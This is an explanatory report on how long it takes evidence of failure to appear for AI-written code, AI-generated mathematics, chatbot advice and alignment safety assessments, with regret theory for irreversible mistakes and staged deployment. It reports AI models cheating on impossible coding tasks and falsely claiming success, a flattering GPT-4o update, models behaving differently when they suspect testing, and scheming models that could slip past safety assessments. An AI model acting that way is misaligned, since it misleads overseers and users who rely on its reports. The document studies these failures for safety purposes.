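AI bug-finding also makes it harder to interpret statistics on how long flaws stay hidden. A new search tool first finds flaws that have accumulated over many years. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes one such flaw, a conflict between two security settings that nobody had noticed for 21 years. The average age of newly discovered flaws can therefore rise even while developers catch new mistakes sooner. To tell whether flaws are being found faster, one would have to compare them by the date they entered the code.

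### Errors in research

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts containing an unreleased model's full or partial solutions to 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the company also revised 14 others, repairing the proofs in some.

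The one-day latency is measured only from publication. The file name of one withdrawn manuscript includes the date September 18, so if the model wrote it then, the error was 19 days old. Reports also differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, citing *Scientific American*. If the internal audit found it, the case provides little evidence of how quickly independent readers notice errors in AI-written mathematics.

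The errors found after one day were also the easiest to find. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Few people can check any given paper. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked through thirty in his own field and considered only seven relevant.

Journals often take years to retract a paper. In *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (2013), Steen, Casadevall and Fang examined 2,047 retracted articles and found an average of 33 months between publication and retraction. The average was 50 months for articles published up to 2002 and 24 months for later ones. Journals may have become faster, but a 2013 study can't include a 2010 paper that is retracted in 2018, and Steen and his colleagues note that some flawed recent articles had probably not come to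 light yet.

Newer figures for COVID-19 papers show much shorter delays. Science Chronicle (2025) reports medians of 29 days for preprints, which are posted before peer review, and 139 days for journal articles. Unusually many people read those papers closely, so the figures are probably a poor guide to fields that get less scrutiny. A more ordinary case is a May 2025 study which claimed that ChatGPT greatly improves students' learning. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports that other papers had cited it hundreds of times before its publisher retracted it in 2026, at least seven months after publication.

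Time to retraction is longer than evidence latency when a reader spots an error early and the journal then investigates for a year. Averages make it look shorter because they leave out flawed papers that are never retracted.

Mathematicians can avoid most of this wait by writing proofs in the language Lean, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules and a small program checks them all. A sign error would make some step produce a different statement from the one the next step needs. The check would then fail the first time anyone ran it, without waiting for a reader to notice the error.

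Lean also limits how far an error can spread. If a proof uses a theorem from an earlier one, Lean accepts it only if the earlier proof also passes or the theorem is listed as an assumption. With Lean, readers of the two dependent manuscripts would have known exactly what those manuscripts relied on. People still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one the paper announces, but they only need to read the statement and its definitions, not the proof.

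About 42% of OpenAI's main results came with Lean proofs, which allow errors to be caught with almost no delay. The rest rely on readers to check them, so their errors may take years to surface. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. The delay in checking the others would then have come before publication, when no one outside the company could build on a mistake.

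Experiments and measurements have no comparable checker. In most sciences, and in automated research on AI alignment, an error can stay hidden until someone repeats the work.

### Harm from advice

People harmed by a chatbot's bad advice often never connect the harm to the advice. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk documented an exception in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide bought online. Bromide leaves the body slowly, so it builds up with daily use. After three months he came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, and he spent three weeks in the hospital.

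The doctors could trace the poisoning to the diet only because the man eventually told them about it. They never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, but judging by the dates, they thought he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. By the time they published the case, OpenAI had newer models.

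OpenAI corrected another problem within days. On April 25, 2025, it released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it began withdrawing the update on April 28. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. Small-scale trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off.

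The correction was quick because anyone could recognize the flattery in a single answer. The three days therefore measure only how long the behavior took to detect. If someone made a bad medical or financial decision because of a flattering answer, the harm may have appeared months later, and withdrawing the update would not have undone it. The ratings failed as a surrogate in the same way as the immediate ratings in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment.

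Developers rarely learn how a chatbot's advice turned out. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a credit-assignment problem, because an outcome that arrives weeks later, mixed with everything else in a person's life, is hard to attribute to any one answer. Companies therefore train on immediate, plentiful signals such as ratings and continued use. The paper also cites press reports of users who slid into delusions, in which families describe weeks of growing reliance on a chatbot rather than one disastrous reply. Testing one conversation at a time would miss this pattern.

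Long-term studies of users can measure such effects directly. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial of 2,302 people in the UK. Those in the advice groups talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and three-quarters of them later reported following its advice. They felt better at first, but after two to three weeks they were no better off than a control group. A company that asked users how they felt right after the conversation would have recorded a benefit that didn't last.

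Even these studies are short. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews trials that lasted three to twelve weeks, including a three-week study of how flattering AI affects users' view of their relationships, two four-week studies of loneliness and psychological dependence, and a twelve-week study of intimacy with chatbots. Even the twelve-week trial was slightly shorter than the time it took the man in the bromide case to reach the hospital. Participants drop out of long trials, and those who remain may behave differently because they know researchers are reading their conversations.

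Trials also work best for effects that many users share, such as a small average rise in loneliness, and rare harms need a different method. If one user in 100,000 receives dangerous dietary advice, a trial with 1,000 participants has about a 1% chance of including such a person, however long it runs. Case reports can show that this kind of harm occurs, but not how often, since nobody knows how many similar cases doctors missed.

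### The measured latencies compared

| Domain | Typical latency | Source | What the figure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious patterns in AI-written code | Most gone within weeks, 23% still present | Liu and colleagues | Whether the pattern did harm, and whether anyone noticed it |
| Reverts of AI-written code | 6% to 15% of changes within 90 days | Kraishan | Faults that appear later, and quiet rewrites |
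| Security flaws in older code | Median of 438 days until the fix | Li and Paxson | Flaws that nobody has found |
| Security flaws in older code | About 218 weeks until disclosure | GitHub | When the flaw really entered the code, so the figure is probably too long |
| Crashes found by fuzzing | Median of 324 days, then 2 days to repair | Keller and colleagues | Faults that cause no crash |
| Repair of flaws found by AI | 12% patched by November 2026 | Anthropic | Unannounced fixes, and partners' own software |
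| AI-written mathematics | 1 day from publication to withdrawal | Retraction Watch | Errors still hidden in proofs without a Lean check |
| COVID-19 research | Median of 29 days for preprints, 139 for journal articles | Science Chronicle | Flawed papers that nobody retracted |
| Retracted research in general | Average of 33 months | Steen and colleagues | Flawed papers that nobody retracted |
| Dietary advice | About 3 months until hospital treatment | Eichenberger and colleagues | How often such harm occurs |
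| Flattering chatbot | 3 days until the rollback began | OpenAI | Later results of decisions based on its answers |
| Repeated chatbot use | Unknown, with trials of 3 to 12 weeks | Mitchell and colleagues | Slower effects, rare harms and people who dropped out |

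## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Late evidence is useful only while there are later decisions to improve. A company that learns of a fault in its coding assistant after ninety days can retrain the assistant and repair much of the damage. But if the fault destroyed the only copy of its customers' records, the company may go out of business, leaving no later decisions to improve. The usual regret bounds do not hold when mistakes are irreversible, even if feedback is immediate.

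### Traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example with two actions, a and b. A learner earns 1 in every round as long as it chooses a. If it ever chooses b, it earns 0 in every later round, whatever it does. Kosoy calls this state a trap. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles.

For the coding assistant, a and b could be two clean-up commands. Both free disk space, but one also erases the company's data. If the assistant can't tell in advance which one does this, an argument like the one about unreported harm applies. The assistant chooses a first with the same probability p in both environments, so its expected regret is about pT in one and (1 − p)T in the other, and at least one of these is T/2 or more.

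Over a year of 365,000 changes, that is at least 182,500. The assistant learns which command is dangerous the first time it uses it, but by then the knowledge is useless. Limiting the size of each loss doesn't help, because no single round's loss exceeds 1 and the damage comes from losing all the later rounds.

Most of the theory of learning in changing environments rules out traps by assuming either that the learner can get from any state to any other, or that the environment resets after each "episode", as a video game does. Kosoy points out that algorithms built for resets eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they have to try everything.

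*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result about agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never completely stop exploring, because some rare opportunity might still give more reward than anything it has seen. If the agent can't get near-maximal reward forever, every event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to cause. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could no longer destroy itself.

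The standard definition of optimality compares an agent with the best policy from its current position. A destroyed agent therefore still counts as optimal, because every policy does equally badly in a trap. A regret measure that takes the learner's past as given has the same defect.

### One loss without a limit

A single loss can also be too large for any later success to offset. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can act or abstain on each request. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner knows that acting is good for one familiar kind of request, and that the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from it.

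Suppose half of all requests are at distance 2, a quarter at distance 4, an eighth at distance 8, and so on. Each group adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward for acting falls at a constant rate with distance, a learner that always acts on its first request has infinite expected regret after one round. Many bandit algorithms start this way, by trying every option once.

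Caution prevents this but can't always produce a good result. Suppose every request is at distance T, and acting might either earn 1 each time or lose LT − 1. If L = 1 and T = 365,000, a year of the assistant's work, one trial loses 364,999 if acting is harmful, and never acting forgoes 365,000 if acting is safe. The learner can't find out whether acting is safe without the trial, so its regret grows in proportion to T in one of the two cases.

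Liaw and Plaut's own algorithm acts only within a trusted distance of the familiar request, and stops acting where its evidence already shows harm. If requests come independently from one fixed distribution, its regret grows more slowly than T. But doing nothing isn't always harmless for a coding assistant, since leaving a security hole open may do more harm than a risky fix.

### Multiplying chances instead of adding losses

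*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) changes the objective to the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. The payoff μₜ of a decision is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before, so the chance of avoiding it in every round is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. The learner may ask a mentor what to do, and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

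In this model, a small average risk is not good enough. If each change has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 changes without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of getting through a year is practically zero. A learner whose excess risk per decision falls as 1/√T is no-regret in the ordinary sense, but its total excess risk is about √T, so catastrophe becomes nearly certain as T grows. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero, not just the average.

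The learner must also be able to apply advice to new cases. They assume "local generalization", which means that following the mentor's advice for a similar situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations. Even then, they prove that a learner can't succeed in general unless it keeps asking for help in a fixed share of rounds. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the learner is almost certain to cause it.

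The proof places situations on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The risk of the other is zero at the section's edges and rises to a small peak in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, knowing which action is safe throughout one section doesn't help predict which is safe throughout the next.

With L = 1 and 10,000 sections, each wrong action carries an average risk of irreversible harm of 1 in 40,000. If the assistant asks 1,000 questions in a year, it has no advice for at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. It then makes about 164,000 wrong decisions, and its chance of avoiding irreversible harm all year is about 1.6%.

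### How asking for help can work

The positive result applies when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning. This excludes the example above, where the number of separate rules grows with T. Plaut and colleagues then give an algorithm for which both the total regret and the share of rounds with a question go to zero. It has two parts:

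- An ordinary online learner predicts what the mentor would do. It asks the mentor at random times and gives more weight to policies that agree with the answers.
- Before acting on a prediction, the algorithm looks for a past situation in which the mentor recommended the same action. If the closest one is further away than a threshold ε, it asks the mentor instead.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the learner makes. The familiarity check limits the added risk of each mistake to Lε, because the mentor has approved the same action in a situation at most ε away. The total added risk is therefore at most Lε times the number of mistakes.

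*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a method that works with any suitable online learner. These rough figures apply the paper's settings to a year of the assistant's work, assuming that one number describes each situation and L = 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms. The assistant asks about 14,850 random questions and makes about 25 mistakes. The threshold is 0.0017, so the total added risk is 25 × 0.0017, or about 4%. The familiarity check adds only about 600 questions.

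The guarantee weakens quickly as situations take more numbers to describe. With n numbers, both the share of changes that need a question and the bound on total added risk are of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). For the assistant's year, this is 34% with five numbers and 56% with ten. Getting it down to 1% with ten numbers would take 10⁴⁴ changes. Plaut and colleagues say the method isn't ready for practical use, but suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

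### From avoiding catastrophe to doing well

The 2025 paper also covers environments where actions change the state permanently and the learner must earn rewards as well as survive. It compares the learner's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. A learner that falls into a trap in the first round therefore has a regret of about T, instead of counting as optimal from then on.

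In this setting, regret can't go to zero, but it can grow more slowly than T. Plaut and colleagues prove that it is at most T + 1 times the total added risk in the catastrophe model. The factor T + 1 appears because one wrong step may lead to a state where the learner earns nothing in any later round. If the total chance of such a step stayed at 5% however long the run, the expected loss could be 5% of all rewards. The total risk must therefore shrink towards zero as T grows, so an ordinary no-regret guarantee against catastrophe isn't enough. For the assistant with one number per situation, the bound is about 14,850, or 0.04 per change.

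### What the mentor has to know

The learner's only feedback in these models is the mentor's recommended action, and it never observes a payoff. It receives the recommendation without delay, in the same round as its question. It can therefore learn to avoid a fault that takes ninety days to appear without waiting ninety days.

But the mentor, like the overseer in Christiano's low-stakes argument, may not know about the fault. If it doesn't, it will recommend the harmful command, and the learner will incur zero regret by copying it. The proofs also assume that the mentor's policy never changes. If the mentor hears about the fault on day ninety and changes its advice, this assumption fails and the learner's stored answers are out of date.

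The mentor also has to be extremely safe. If each change carries a one-in-a-million risk that the mentor causes a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year of the assistant's work is about 31%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a risk of about one in 36 million per change. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

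Kosoy's advisor can be less skilled, as long as it never enters a trap and has some minimum chance of choosing the best action in each state. The learner hands a decision to the advisor whenever it can't rule out that its preferred action is a trap, and it can eventually outperform the advisor. For a planning horizon of 365,000 rounds, it hands over on the order of 25 decisions, ignoring the other factors in the bound. But the proof requires a finite list of possible environments that includes the true one, and nobody could write such a list for a large company's software.

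### When actions change later conditions

Many actions are neither harmless nor fatal but change the conditions for everything that follows. If losses depend on the whole history of decisions, there are two ways to compare a learner with a fixed policy u:

Ordinary regret = Σ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, u)

Policy regret = Σ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(u, …, u)

Ordinary regret compares the learner's loss in each round with the loss the comparator's action would have caused given the learner's actual history. Policy regret, which Arora and colleagues introduced for bandit problems, instead uses the loss that would have occurred if the learner had followed the comparator from the start.

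Ordinary regret and policy regret differ most when the first action fixes every later loss. Suppose the assistant first chooses between two database layouts, one that makes every later change faulty and one that causes no faults. If it chooses the bad layout, its ordinary regret is zero because every policy would produce the same faults from then on. Its policy regret is about T.

Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm could reduce its ordinary regret by raising the losses of the actions it is compared with. If one action always causes every action to have the maximum loss in the next round, a learner that keeps repeating it will have low ordinary regret while losing as much as possible.

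Low ordinary regret and low policy regret can also be incompatible. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, construct a game in which the reward depends on the current action and the two before it:

| Last two actions | Current action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The same | The same again | ½ |
| The same | Different | 1 |
| Different | Any | 0 |

A player who always repeats one action earns T/2, the best possible total, but has an ordinary regret of about T/2, because switching in any single round would have earned 1 instead of ½. A player who alternates between two actions earns nothing but has zero ordinary regret, because no single switch would have earned anything either. A company that judged its assistant by ordinary regret would prefer the player who alternates. The paper also proves that this conflict disappears in games where both sides use learning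 algorithms that change their behavior gradually, as Exp3 does.

When losses depend only on the current action and the m before it, the conversion by Arora and colleagues keeps policy regret under control. It holds each action for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and gives the base algorithm only the average loss of the batch. Earlier choices can distort at most the first m rounds of each batch. If the base algorithm's ordinary regret is at most R(n) after n rounds, policy regret is at most

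τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the distortion but leave fewer batches to learn from. For bandit algorithms with regret of order √T, the best batch length gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). For Exp3 with ten options, the bound for a year of the assistant's work is about 113,000 if each change affects only the next ten changes. If the effects last a day, or 1,000 changes, the bound is larger than the number of changes and is therefore uninformative.

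Bounded memory works here because it makes every mistake temporary. A company can approximate it by keeping backups and making changes easy to reverse. A bad database layout that a thousand later changes rely on will affect the system for much longer than a bad button color.

### Safety assessments that fail at deployment

AI companies plan to use AI systems to research how to align the next, more capable systems. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this research could contain serious errors that come to light only when a company deploys a misaligned system. Buhl and Pfau, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the debate safety case.

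In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI agents helps human researchers produce an overall safety assessment of the next. The assessment estimates the probability that the new system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the new system, which then helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but they think the plan could still fail, because researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the real system.

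Human judgment of such questions is often wrong, and the paper gives several reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot than errors in human research:

- Training rewards research that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss.
- AI agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.
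- Agents produce so much work that reviewers have less time for each piece.
- Arguments about systems more capable than humans may use concepts that humans can't follow.

Even correct papers can add up to a wrong assessment if their uncertainties are correlated. Agents share weights, training data and training methods; human reviewers share biases; and papers share assumptions. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of missing that a system is scheming. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten miss it would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all fail when it is false, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%.

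Some of the evidence concerns errors that are still easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The argument depends on how often subtle errors in alignment research get past expert review, which these tests don't measure.

In most sciences, repeated testing eventually exposes errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a new theory persuaded them otherwise. Their mistake lasted decades but did little harm. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, however, the event that reveals the error may also be the catastrophe.

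A year earlier, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith had made a more hopeful case. He distinguishes research that people can check by experiment or formal proof from "conceptual" research, which they can judge only by thinking about whether the arguments are right. Much alignment research can be checked by experiment or proof, and people have a good record of judging such work in other sciences. Carlsmith proposes automating this research first, then using the automated researchers to improve methods for judging conceptual work. They could, for instance, run many experiments on how models' behavior carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. He also expects companies to invest heavily in these methods, since the difficulty of checking AI work slows commercial automation too.

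Both sides agree that conceptual work is hard to check. They differ more on how much of the problem remains after researchers automate the checkable part. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even routine experiments involve many small judgments, and that moving from test results to a verdict on a new system always requires a judgment that is hard to check. A proof checker such as Lean can't establish that an honesty test measures honesty. Carlsmith's proposal would still make the remaining judgments better informed, though he considers failure plausible. His argument is a stronger case for starting with checkable research than for trusting the final assessment.

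### Correction during deployment

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has argued that continuing to train a misaligned system after deployment doesn't much change the risk. Learning online for n steps is equivalent to training for n steps and then deploying the model for step n + 1, except that the earlier steps also took place in the real world. If the model does something terrible at the next step, the developers can train it not to do so again. But a catastrophic outcome is one that nobody can recover from, so the correction comes too late.

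The objection is sound for a model whose first serious failure is irreversible, but weaker if smaller failures come first. Hubinger accepts that a deceptive model gives a useful warning if it misbehaves early, in ways people can recover from. He also notes that continued training might make such a model wait longer before it acts against its developers, which would remove the warning. A model that misbehaves only when it expects to succeed would also give no warning.

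When failures don't involve deception, the value of a warning depends on how soon the evidence of failure appears. Suppose an assistant causes a recoverable failure once in 10,000 changes on average and an irreversible one once in a million, both at random, and the company stops using it as soon as it notices a failure. If the company notices failures immediately, the chance that an irreversible one comes first is about 1%. If it takes ninety days to notice a recoverable failure, and the assistant makes 90,000 more changes during that time, the chance of an irreversible failure before the company stops it rises to about 9.5%.

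## Limiting the number of decisions whose outcome is unknown

In the example of recoverable and irreversible failures, waiting ninety days for evidence raised the risk of an irreversible failure from about 1% to 9.5%, because the assistant made 90,000 more changes in the meantime. A company that can't shorten the wait can still limit the number of changes. It might allow 3,000, then wait until it knows all their outcomes before allowing another 3,000. On average, it would notice a recoverable failure after 3.9 batches, or about 11,600 changes. The risk of an irreversible failure would fall to about 1.2%, but those batches would take almost a year.

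Capping the backlog at B decisions limits the harm before the first correction to B × h, where h is the most harm one decision can do. With the cap in place, a longer latency mainly reduces how much work the assistant can do. By Little's law, a cap of 3,000 and a latency of ninety days allow an average of 33 decisions a day.

### A pilot of 3,000 changes

The figure of 3,000 is based on a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 changes, independently. The chance that n changes include no case of this harm is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995, so about 3,000 outcomes give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

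The coding assistant makes 3,000 changes in three days. The company then stops using it for ninety days, so 3,000 outcomes are unknown instead of 90,000. If each change can do up to $1,000 of harm, the worst-case total falls from $90 million to $3 million.

The pilot is likely to miss rarer harms. It has a 26% chance of showing a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 changes, and detecting such a harm reliably would require about 30,000 outcomes.

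After n outcomes without a case, the company can rule out harm rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. To expect no more than three cases in the backlog even at that rate, it has to keep the backlog at or below n, so the number of clean outcomes can double with each batch. Starting from 3,000, the company needs six batches and about 21 months before it can run the assistant at 1,000 changes a day without interruption. The developer would probably have replaced the model long before then.

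Replacing the model matters because the pilot's results apply only to the model that the company tested and to the users and tasks of those three days. A pilot in the first week of a month, for example, may not include month-end accounts. When OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models, it acknowledged that "No evaluation can represent every product configuration, multi-step attack, or real-world workflow", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*.

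Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. This should be less of a problem in a pilot on customers' real work than in an artificial test, provided the model can't tell the pilot from later use.

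### When waiting is worth the lost benefit

A company that stops using the assistant after the pilot sees the pilot's outcomes on the same days as one that keeps using it. The only difference is the 90,000 changes that the company that continues makes in the meantime, with their benefits and harm.

Let v be the benefit of one change, q the probability that the assistant has a serious flaw, and H the average harm per change if it does. Stopping gives up 90,000 × v and avoids an expected harm of 90,000 × q × H. It is therefore the better choice on average if

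q × H > v.

The number of changes cancels, so a longer latency raises the stakes without changing which choice is better.

Suppose each change is worth $5 and a flaw would make every change do $1,000 of harm. If the chance of a flaw is 1%, the expected harm is $10 per change, and stopping saves $450,000 on average. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected harm is $1 per change, and stopping costs $360,000 on average.

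If a flaw harms only 1 in 1,000 changes, H is a thousandth of the cost of one case of harm. If the company estimates a 10% chance of such a flaw, stopping is worth its cost only when each case costs more than $50,000.

The formula treats a loss of $90 million as 90,000 times as bad as a loss of $1,000, which is wrong for a company that the larger loss would bankrupt. Such a company can multiply H by a weight when the loss is very large. In the example with a 0.1% chance of a flaw, any weight above 5 makes stopping the better choice.

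### Staying close to a known baseline

A company usually has a policy it already trusts, such as an older model with known faults, and can depart from it gradually. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies a bandit learner with adversarial losses, delayed feedback and a trusted baseline. The goal is low regret against the best fixed policy and almost no regret against the baseline.

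The baseline must choose every option with probability at least δ, for some δ greater than zero. If the baseline always chose the same option, a learner with constant regret against it would have to choose that option almost every time. The learner would never find out that another option had become better, and its worst-case regret would grow in proportion to T.

The algorithm mixes the baseline with an ordinary learner for delayed feedback:

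1. It follows the learner with probability α and the baseline otherwise. At first α is 1/R, where R is the learner's regret bound, so even a learner that does as badly as its bound allows adds only about 1 to the total loss.
2. It compares the baseline with the learner on the outcomes that have arrived. If the baseline is behind by more than a threshold of at least 2R, it doubles α and restarts the learner.
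3. Each phase that ends in this way has gained on the baseline, by at least 1, 2, 4 and so on. In phase k the algorithm can lose at most 2^(k−1), and the earlier phases have gained at least 2^(k−1) − 1, so the net loss is at most 1.

Delay can make the second step unreliable, because missing outcomes could reverse the comparison. Hu and colleagues therefore raise the threshold by twice the largest backlog that a total delay D allows, divided by δ. Since D isn't known in advance, the algorithm starts with a low estimate, then doubles it and restarts whenever the total delay exceeds it. Because of these restarts, regret against the baseline is of order log D with delay, whereas it is constant without delay.

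Regret against the best fixed policy is of order √(T/δ) + √(D/δ), up to logarithmic factors, and Hu and colleagues prove that no algorithm with such a baseline guarantee can improve on this order. Suppose the coding assistant's baseline uses a trusted policy for 91% of changes and nine other policies for 1% each, so δ is 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a year's work is about 6,000 with no delay, 197,000 with a one-day delay, and 1.8 million with a ninety-day delay, which is more than the number of changes.

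The guarantee against the baseline is much stronger, but the assistant may achieve it by learning almost nothing. A one-day latency adds about 5.4 million to the threshold after a year, and the baseline can't actually be more than 365,000 behind by then, so the assistant would almost certainly follow the baseline all year. In Hu and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm departed from the baseline and still kept its losses close to the baseline's. But those runs had only 50,000 rounds, too few to reach the thresholds in the proof, so the simulations presumably used smaller constants.

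This regret also leaves out a drawback of the baseline, which uses policies the company doesn't fully trust for 9% of changes, or about 33,000 a year. If one of these policies might destroy data, the company should remove it from the list.

### Learning to avoid the worst outcomes

Regret normally measures average loss, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose every change under policy A costs $10 to clean up, while under policy B one change in 1,000 costs $10,000 and the rest cost nothing. Both average $10 per change. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a common measure of the average loss in the worst share α of cases, distinguishes them. At α = 1%, CVaR is $10 for A and $1,000 for B.

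Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Learning with Delayed Feedback*, present algorithms that minimize CVaR when outcomes are late. In each round, the learner shifts its setting slightly, collects a batch of outcomes and uses them to estimate the average loss in the tail. When a late batch arrives, the learner moves its setting in the direction that seems to lower this tail loss. The version that tries two opposite shifts per round has a regret of order

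(T^(1−a/4) + √(T + D)) × √(1 + d_max·P) + d_max,

up to logarithmic factors. Here d_max is the maximum delay, P is the distance the best setting moves (at least 1), and a, between 0 and 2, depends on how many outcomes the learner collects.

Tail losses take a lot of data to estimate. The error bound for CVaR is proportional to 1/(α√m) for m outcomes, so guaranteeing the same accuracy for the worst 1% as for the overall average takes 10,000 times as many outcomes. With a = 1, Wang and colleagues' example sampling schedule would use about 125,000 outcomes per shift over 500 rounds.

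The method was tested on simulated parking prices, with occupancy reports up to ten weeks late and occasional surges in demand. A learner that minimized the average loss had severe overcrowding about 10.5% of the time. One that minimized the worst tenth of losses had it 8.5% of the time. However, its average loss was higher, and it did worse for a while after the target occupancy changed.

The learner must know the maximum delay in advance, and the guarantee doesn't apply if an outcome takes longer. A company can't supply that maximum if it doesn't know how long its faults take to appear. The theory also covers only losses that are convex and bounded.

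### Following up only some decisions

Even a company that lets its assistant run freely may be unable to follow every change for ninety days. Following a change might mean having an engineer check the affected records every week. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays*, assume that the learner can follow at most C past decisions at once, and sees a decision's outcome only if it follows that decision throughout the delay. This cap limits how many decisions the learner can follow, not how many it can make, so it does not limit the damage before the first correction.

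For a fixed delay d, following everything requires a capacity of d + 1, but far less is enough. The learner divides its decisions into batches of about d/(C − 1), uses one option throughout each batch, and follows one randomly chosen decision from it. Because the choice is random, that outcome is representative of the batch on average. With bandit feedback, the best possible regret is of order

√(TK + TKd/C + Td ln K).

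The last term comes from the delay, and more follow-up can't reduce it. Once the capacity C exceeds K/ln K, which is about 4 for K = 10 options, the middle term is smaller than the last. With full information, a small constant capacity is enough, because each outcome reveals the losses of all options.

With a one-day latency and a capacity of five, the coding assistant would follow one change in 250. Its regret bound for a year, ignoring constants, would be about 39,700, compared with 29,100 if the company followed every change.

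When delays vary, the learner may not know how long to follow each decision. Ryabchenko and colleagues therefore draw a random time limit for each one, usually short but occasionally very long. The chance of following a decision for at least j rounds is roughly proportional to C/(j ln T). Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows like ln T, the expected number of decisions being followed at once is of order C, and the learner rarely runs out of capacity. Outcomes with long delays are less likely to be seen, so the algorithm gives them proportionally more weight. The algorithm needs a known maximum delay and a capacity of order ln T, which is about 13 for a year of the assistant's work.

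These results concern average losses between 0 and 1, so a capacity that is enough for them may miss rare harm. Following one change in 250 gives 1,460 outcomes a year, which have a 77% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 changes. The pilot reaches a 95% chance with three days of changes, but the company has to follow all 3,000.

### How AI developers stage releases

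AI developers also release models in steps, mostly based on safeguards and misuse rather than a count of outcomes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees for practical work, and release to outside users. A model needs a safety review before each new stage, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

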